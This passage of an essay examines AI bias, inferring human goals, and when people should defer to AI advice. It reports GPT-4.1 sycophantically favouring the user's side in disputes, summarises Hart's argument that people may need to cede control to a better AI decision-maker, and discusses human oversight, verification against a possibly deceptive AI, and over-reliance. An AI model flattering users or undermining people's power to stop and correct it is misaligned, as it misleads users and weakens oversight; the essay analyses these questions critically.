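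Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. A gap of 9.24 changes the odds by a factor of about 10,000, but even that may not reverse a decision. If the odds of "yes" fell from 1,000,000:1 to 100:1, the model would still answer "yes" 99% of the time.

The instructions did reduce the models' average preference for some groups. This is compatible with the larger gaps, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. When told to ignore race and gender, both models also became generally more inclined to say "yes". In other cases they overcorrected, as people sometimes do. GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men for a scholarship, but when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by almost three times as much.

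Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool for sending questions to a fresh copy of itself. The copy receives only the question, so race and gender cannot affect its answer if the question leaves them out. GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time when told to ignore race and gender, and 35% of the time when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. It never used the tool when told not to discriminate. Its questions to the copy sometimes still included "he" or "she".

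To see how the models would use a properly blind answer, the researchers themselves removed the facts and gave the models the copy's reply. Both models usually adopted it. Their answers were then closer to the blind answers than they had been with no instructions, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

Researchers can rerun a language model's decision with one fact changed and measure the bias in a single case, but nobody can do this with an employer's decision. The employer can consult a colleague who has not met the candidate, but the colleague may have different standards, so the answer does not show what the employer would have decided without meeting the candidate. Language models may therefore inherit human biases and still be much easier to check for them.

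The copy can independently check only the effect of the facts it has not seen. If GPT-4.1 gives too much weight to a well-written application, its copy will too.

A further experiment used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning up after cooking. The models received both sides, one labelled as the user's, and chose which to support. GPT-4.1 favoured the same account by an average of 9.34 logits more when it was labelled as the user's. When instructed not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.94 logits.

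GPT-4.1 was shown the verdict of a copy of itself that did not know which side was the user's. It accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The difference shows that the user's side still had some influence, but "knowingly" suggests intention, which these percentages cannot establish. The figures may be out of date, because by late 2026 both models tested were well behind the best available.

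### Telling goals from mistakes

An AI could in principle share human values without sharing human errors. Someone who wants a new kitchen by Christmas does not want the builder to underestimate how long it will take. The builder can adopt the goal and make a better estimate, but only if they can tell the goal from the mistake.

One of Knipper and colleagues' examples shows the difficulty. A player can take 100 coins for certain, or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth

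0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150

coins on average, so they count the safe choice as a bias. But a player who cares about certainty for its own sake has made no mistake.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. The paper describes a person in two parts. The reward function, R, is what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

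Suppose Maria orders cake every day. Perhaps she wants cake and acts sensibly. Or perhaps she wants to avoid cake and is so perfectly irrational that she always does whatever defeats her own purpose. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner, −p, that acts on every goal as p would act on the reverse of that goal. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

because the two reversals cancel out. The sensible Maria who wants cake and the perfectly irrational Maria who does not will behave identically in every situation. Asking her does not help, because her answer is also behaviour, and both Marias would give the same one.

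Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do to rule out far-fetched ones, does not work here. The description of the irrational Maria is hardly any longer than that of the sensible one, since it only adds the two reversals. An even simpler account is that Maria wants nothing and just behaves as she does. The explanation most of us would accept is more complicated, because it has to specify each of her biases and how strong it is. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

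People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Some assumptions of this kind are hard to dispute. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the same problem in economics. If a researcher can assume that a tennis player wants to win, the player's choices can reveal what the player believes.

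Assuming that people are not perfectly irrational gets rid of the second Maria, but milder versions of the problem remain. Biechy and colleagues prove a result about an observer who sees only what someone chooses, not how the choices turn out. Suppose a diner remembers every good meal correctly but remembers half the bad ones as good. At a restaurant where half the meals are good, she will think that

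0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

or 75%, are good. If she makes the same error everywhere, her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an accurate diner in a town with better restaurants.

An observer who can intervene may do better, for example by arranging a run of terrible meals at the diner's favourite restaurant. If she sees bad meals as good because she expects them to be good, she will keep going back when an accurate diner would leave. But this test would not reveal a diner who overlooks some good meals and judges every bad one correctly, because the terrible meals would seem as bad to her as to an accurate diner. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, similarly find that observers can in some settings, but not others, infer the goals of someone who is still learning.

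An observer could find out whether the diner is mistaken by tasting the food, because her error concerns a fact, but there is no equivalent test for goals. Developers would also have to decide which biases to remove, and *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that many biases serve people well in most circumstances.

Cheung and colleagues treat the preference for inaction in moral dilemmas as a bias, but many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If this belief is one of their values, an AI without it would ignore something they care about, but if it is an error, an AI that shares it will repeat the error to everyone who asks for advice. People's choices in the dilemmas are consistent with either possibility. Researchers could ask people to think again after hearing the arguments, assuming that their considered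 opinions are closer to their real values. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. Even a considered opinion may therefore depend on which argument people heard.

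## When to rely on an AI whose advice people cannot follow

Even an AI free of human errors could leave people worse off if they followed only part of its advice. *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species* opens with the example of a chess player who may ask an AI for the best move once in a game. At the decisive moment, the player thinks there is a way to win but asks the AI anyway, and it gives a move that makes no sense to them. They play it, cannot understand the position that follows, and lose.

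Hart considers three options. The player could ignore the AI and follow their own plan, which may not work. The AI could suggest a move the player can follow up, though perhaps no such move wins. Or the player could let the AI choose every remaining move. Hart then asks readers whether, if lives were at stake, they would want a relative's doctor or commander to take the best action even without understanding it.

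Hart infers that small steps towards a better way of thinking can make things worse, so people sometimes have to adopt it completely. In a reply to a commenter, Hart doubts that humanity can tie its future to a better decision-maker while people insist on staying in control.

### The best move for whom

When a chess program calls a move the best, it assumes that strong play will follow. Suppose the AI's move wins by force, but only if the player then finds five exact moves in a row, with an 80% chance of finding each. The chance of winning is

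0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

A simpler move might let a perfect opponent draw, yet give this player a 50% chance of beating the actual opponent. That move is better if the player has to finish the game, although the AI's own move wins every time if the AI finishes it. So Hart is right that following an expert for one move can be worse than following the expert for the whole game or not at all. But the example works only because the AI ignored who would be playing next.

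An AI can take that into account. In 2024 Karim Hamade, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built chess programs to work with weaker partners, which were programs that imitate amateur players. In one version, either the strong program or its partner was picked at random to play each of the team's moves. Teams led by a program designed to suit its partner beat teams led by a conventional top program, even though the conventional program was stronger on its own. The experiment used no human partners, but it suggests that Hart's second option is better than it sounds.

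### Handing over the whole game

Chess makes the third option look safe because everyone knows what counts as winning and anyone can count the results. Someone who barely knows the rules can find out which of two programs is better by having them play each other a hundred times.

People still have to judge which AI to trust and when, so they do not escape their flaws by deferring. But that judgement can be much easier than the one they hand over. A hospital, for example, can run a trial comparing patients whose doctors follow an AI's advice with patients whose doctors do not. Where nobody can measure the results, people have to choose an AI in some other way, perhaps by how convincing it sounds or by copying everyone else, which is the habit that Hart blames for human error.

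A good record on a task is also weak evidence of an AI's aims outside it. One commenter on Hart's post imagined a Shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, arriving and announcing that it makes better decisions than people and shares their goals. The commenter asked whether people would accept its rule or look for some other arrangement. Hart agreed with the commenter and denied wanting to play down the risks.

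The calculation that makes an animal run from sticks applies here too. If deferring gains G when the AI has good aims and loses L when it does not, it is worthwhile on average only if the probability of good aims, q, is high enough:

q > L / (G + L).

When the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, people need to be more than 99% sure that the AI's aims are good before relying on it. A more capable AI could do more good and also more harm, so greater ability does not by itself reduce how sure they need to be.

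Being able to take back control lowers the risk of relying on an AI, because people can then limit the loss. "Human control" might mean that people approve every decision, or that they keep the power to stop the AI and replace it. Hart's example counts against approving every decision, since a player who overrules a strong program whenever its move looks odd will lose games, but it gives no reason to give up the power to stop and replace the AI.

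### Flaws an AI cannot see in itself

Anthropic defends the second kind of control over its Claude models with an argument much like Hart's. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company tries to train into its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may accidentally be given mistaken beliefs or flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this". Such flaws would come from training rather than evolution, but they would be hidden from the model as evolved flaws are hidden from people.

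Hart's remedy for a hidden flaw is a new decision-maker, whereas Askell and colleagues want an outside check. They ask Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethics, even when it is confident in its reasoning. That confidence would be poor evidence that Claude is right, because a model with flawed values could be just as confident. Claude may still object to an instruction or decline to carry it out.

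Under this arrangement, people will sometimes stop a model that was right, and they are unlikely to notice an error that it has inherited from them. The people in charge also have their own interests. Anthropic, which makes money from Claude, has the final say on safety through its official decision-making processes. Askell and colleagues say the company has internal safeguards against misusing its position and hopes to make its conduct easier for outsiders to trust.

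Anthropic says it ranks safety above ethics for now because current models can cause harm through mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a limited understanding of their situation. It does not think safety ultimately matters more than ethics. Askell and colleagues expect to give Claude more independence as research gives people better grounds for trusting its judgement.

### A proof too long to read

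People can sometimes rely on what an AI produces without trusting or understanding the AI, because they can check the result themselves. If a stranger says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the stranger found them or why the stranger is helping.

The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no version for human readers because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one would take ten years at five minutes a page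 and 40 hours a week.

Checking took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four requirements:

- The formal statement had to say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code had to compile, meaning that a computer could process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
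- The code had to prove that exact statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared them and found that they matched.
- Every step had to be valid. Several checking programs confirmed this, some of them by outside programmers working in different programming languages.

Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, given the usual assumptions of set theory. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with them.

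Only the first requirement called for mathematical judgement, and experts could judge the short statement and its definitions correctly without following the other 17 million lines. The aims of the proof's author did not matter either, because a deceptive AI would still have had to get a false step past every checker.

In a separate check, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independently written checker went through the 1,484,729 pieces of code on which the main theorems depend and found no errors. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped produce. However, the checking programs determined the result, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could run them without Claude.

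Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers, with help from several AI systems. The 265-page second draft rests on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but are still working out why. A proof that people can read can still be wrong. Torres describes a readable 940-page draft proof by a human author that appeared at about the same time. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

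### Advice that people cannot check in time

A chess player can check a suggested checkmate in two by working through every reply, but may have no way to check a suggested quiet move whose benefit appears thirty moves later.

Suppose an AI recommends a new way of funding pensions and predicts it will leave retired people better off in 2066. No program can verify this prediction the way Lean verifies a proof. Economists can check the arithmetic and compare the AI's shorter-term predictions with events, such as how much workers save next year. If those predictions come true, people have some reason to think the AI models the economy well. They have much less reason to think its aims match theirs, since an AI with other aims would need to predict the economy just as well. People would also have to decide what "better off" means and how much today's workers should pay for it.

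A government could try the scheme in one region first, or choose a version it could reverse. If the AI is right, this caution delays some of the benefit, but it also gives people a chance to stop before a mistake affects everyone.

Much AI output is harder to check than it needs to be because there is so much of it. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

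People could also read a random sample of the documents. If 10 out of 1,000 contain a serious mistake, someone who reads 100 of them has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 10%. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing frequent errors but unlikely to prevent a single disaster.

### Relying on AI too much or too little

Experiments show that people often follow AI advice when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced did much worse with wrong suggestions, choosing correctly 45% of the time, compared with 82% when the suggestion was correct.

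In another 2023 study, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. The consultants evidently had trouble telling which kind of task they had.

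People may also benefit too little from an AI that outperforms them. In a 2024 study, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose difficult cases, and let half of them consult GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the rest. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have dismissed good advice, or they may have written worse prompts than the researchers, who had prepared theirs carefully.

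These results give Hart some support. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. This tended to happen where the AI was better than the people. In such tasks, having a person approve each decision can make the decisions worse. But the researchers could compare performance only because the tasks had answers or agreed measures of quality. For the pension scheme, nobody would know whether the advice a person rejected was good or bad.

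Asking the AI to explain itself, which corresponds to Hart's second option, can backfire. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A person may follow every step of an explanation and still miss the mistake. That same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think for themselves, for example by having them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least.

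All these experiments used systems far weaker than those of late 2026. As AI improves, rejecting its advice will do more harm. Its errors will also become rarer, so people may become less inclined to look for them.

In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 56% feared cognitive dependency on AI. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 39% of American chatbot users say they are becoming too dependent on them for answers. These surveys measure worry better than dependence, because people are poor judges of what influences them. Askell and colleagues point out that it can be healthy to rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking what it says, as long as the trust responds to how reliable the source is. A user who would go on trusting a chatbot after it became unreliable does not meet this condition, even if the chatbot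 is accurate today.

### Accusing the other side of bias

People's willingness to rely on AI also depends on how dangerous they think it is, and biases can affect that judgement too. Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter on cognitive biases and global risks describes experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke entered a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did when two of the researchers' helpers sat with them and ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky suggests that people may overlook threats to humanity in the same way, because nobody around them looks worried.

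The chapter is just as useful to someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated. People may find a detailed forecast too convincing, as they did the description of Linda as a feminist bank teller. Yudkowsky admits he once gave a 90% probability that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018, and calls this "complete gibberish". The dates look better now than in 2008, depending on what counts as AI, but he was objecting that the numbers had no basis.

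Anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat nonhuman things as if they were human, can also lead people to fear that an AI will crave power as a human tyrant does, or to trust a chatbot because it is polite, as a kind person would be. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the opposite error of imagining AI as a simple machine, like a runaway lawnmower. It argues that the more realistic danger is a new kind of entity that is indifferent to people and harms them while pursuing something else. That picture may avoid both errors, but it could still be wrong.

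Yudkowsky advises critics to look for factual mistakes first, because almost any unwelcome truth will resemble the product of some bias. He asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" His example is a novel about an asteroid destroying civilisation. A reader might call the novel hysterical, and might be right about the novelist, but would still have to study astronomy to learn how often asteroids hit the Earth.

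Hart's argument makes it easy to skip that step, because a supporter can tell anyone who rejects the argument that the flaw itself keeps them from seeing it. A supporter could say this whether or not the argument was sound, so the reply is no evidence for it.

Both sides could use a survey that Anthropic published on 16 October 2026 to make such accusations, though it concerned AI's abilities and effects on work, not its dangers. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the company's responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 other adults, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

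A sceptic could point out that the staff chose to work at an AI company, profit from its success and spend their days among colleagues who agree with them. The staff could answer that most people expect the future to resemble the present and have seen less of what AI can do at work. Some evidence supports the second point. Among people who use AI in their jobs, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the other adults. But enthusiasts might overestimate the time they save.

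Both accusations could be true without settling what AI will be able to do by 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released five weeks after Anthropic published the survey, is much better evidence on that question than anyone's motives.
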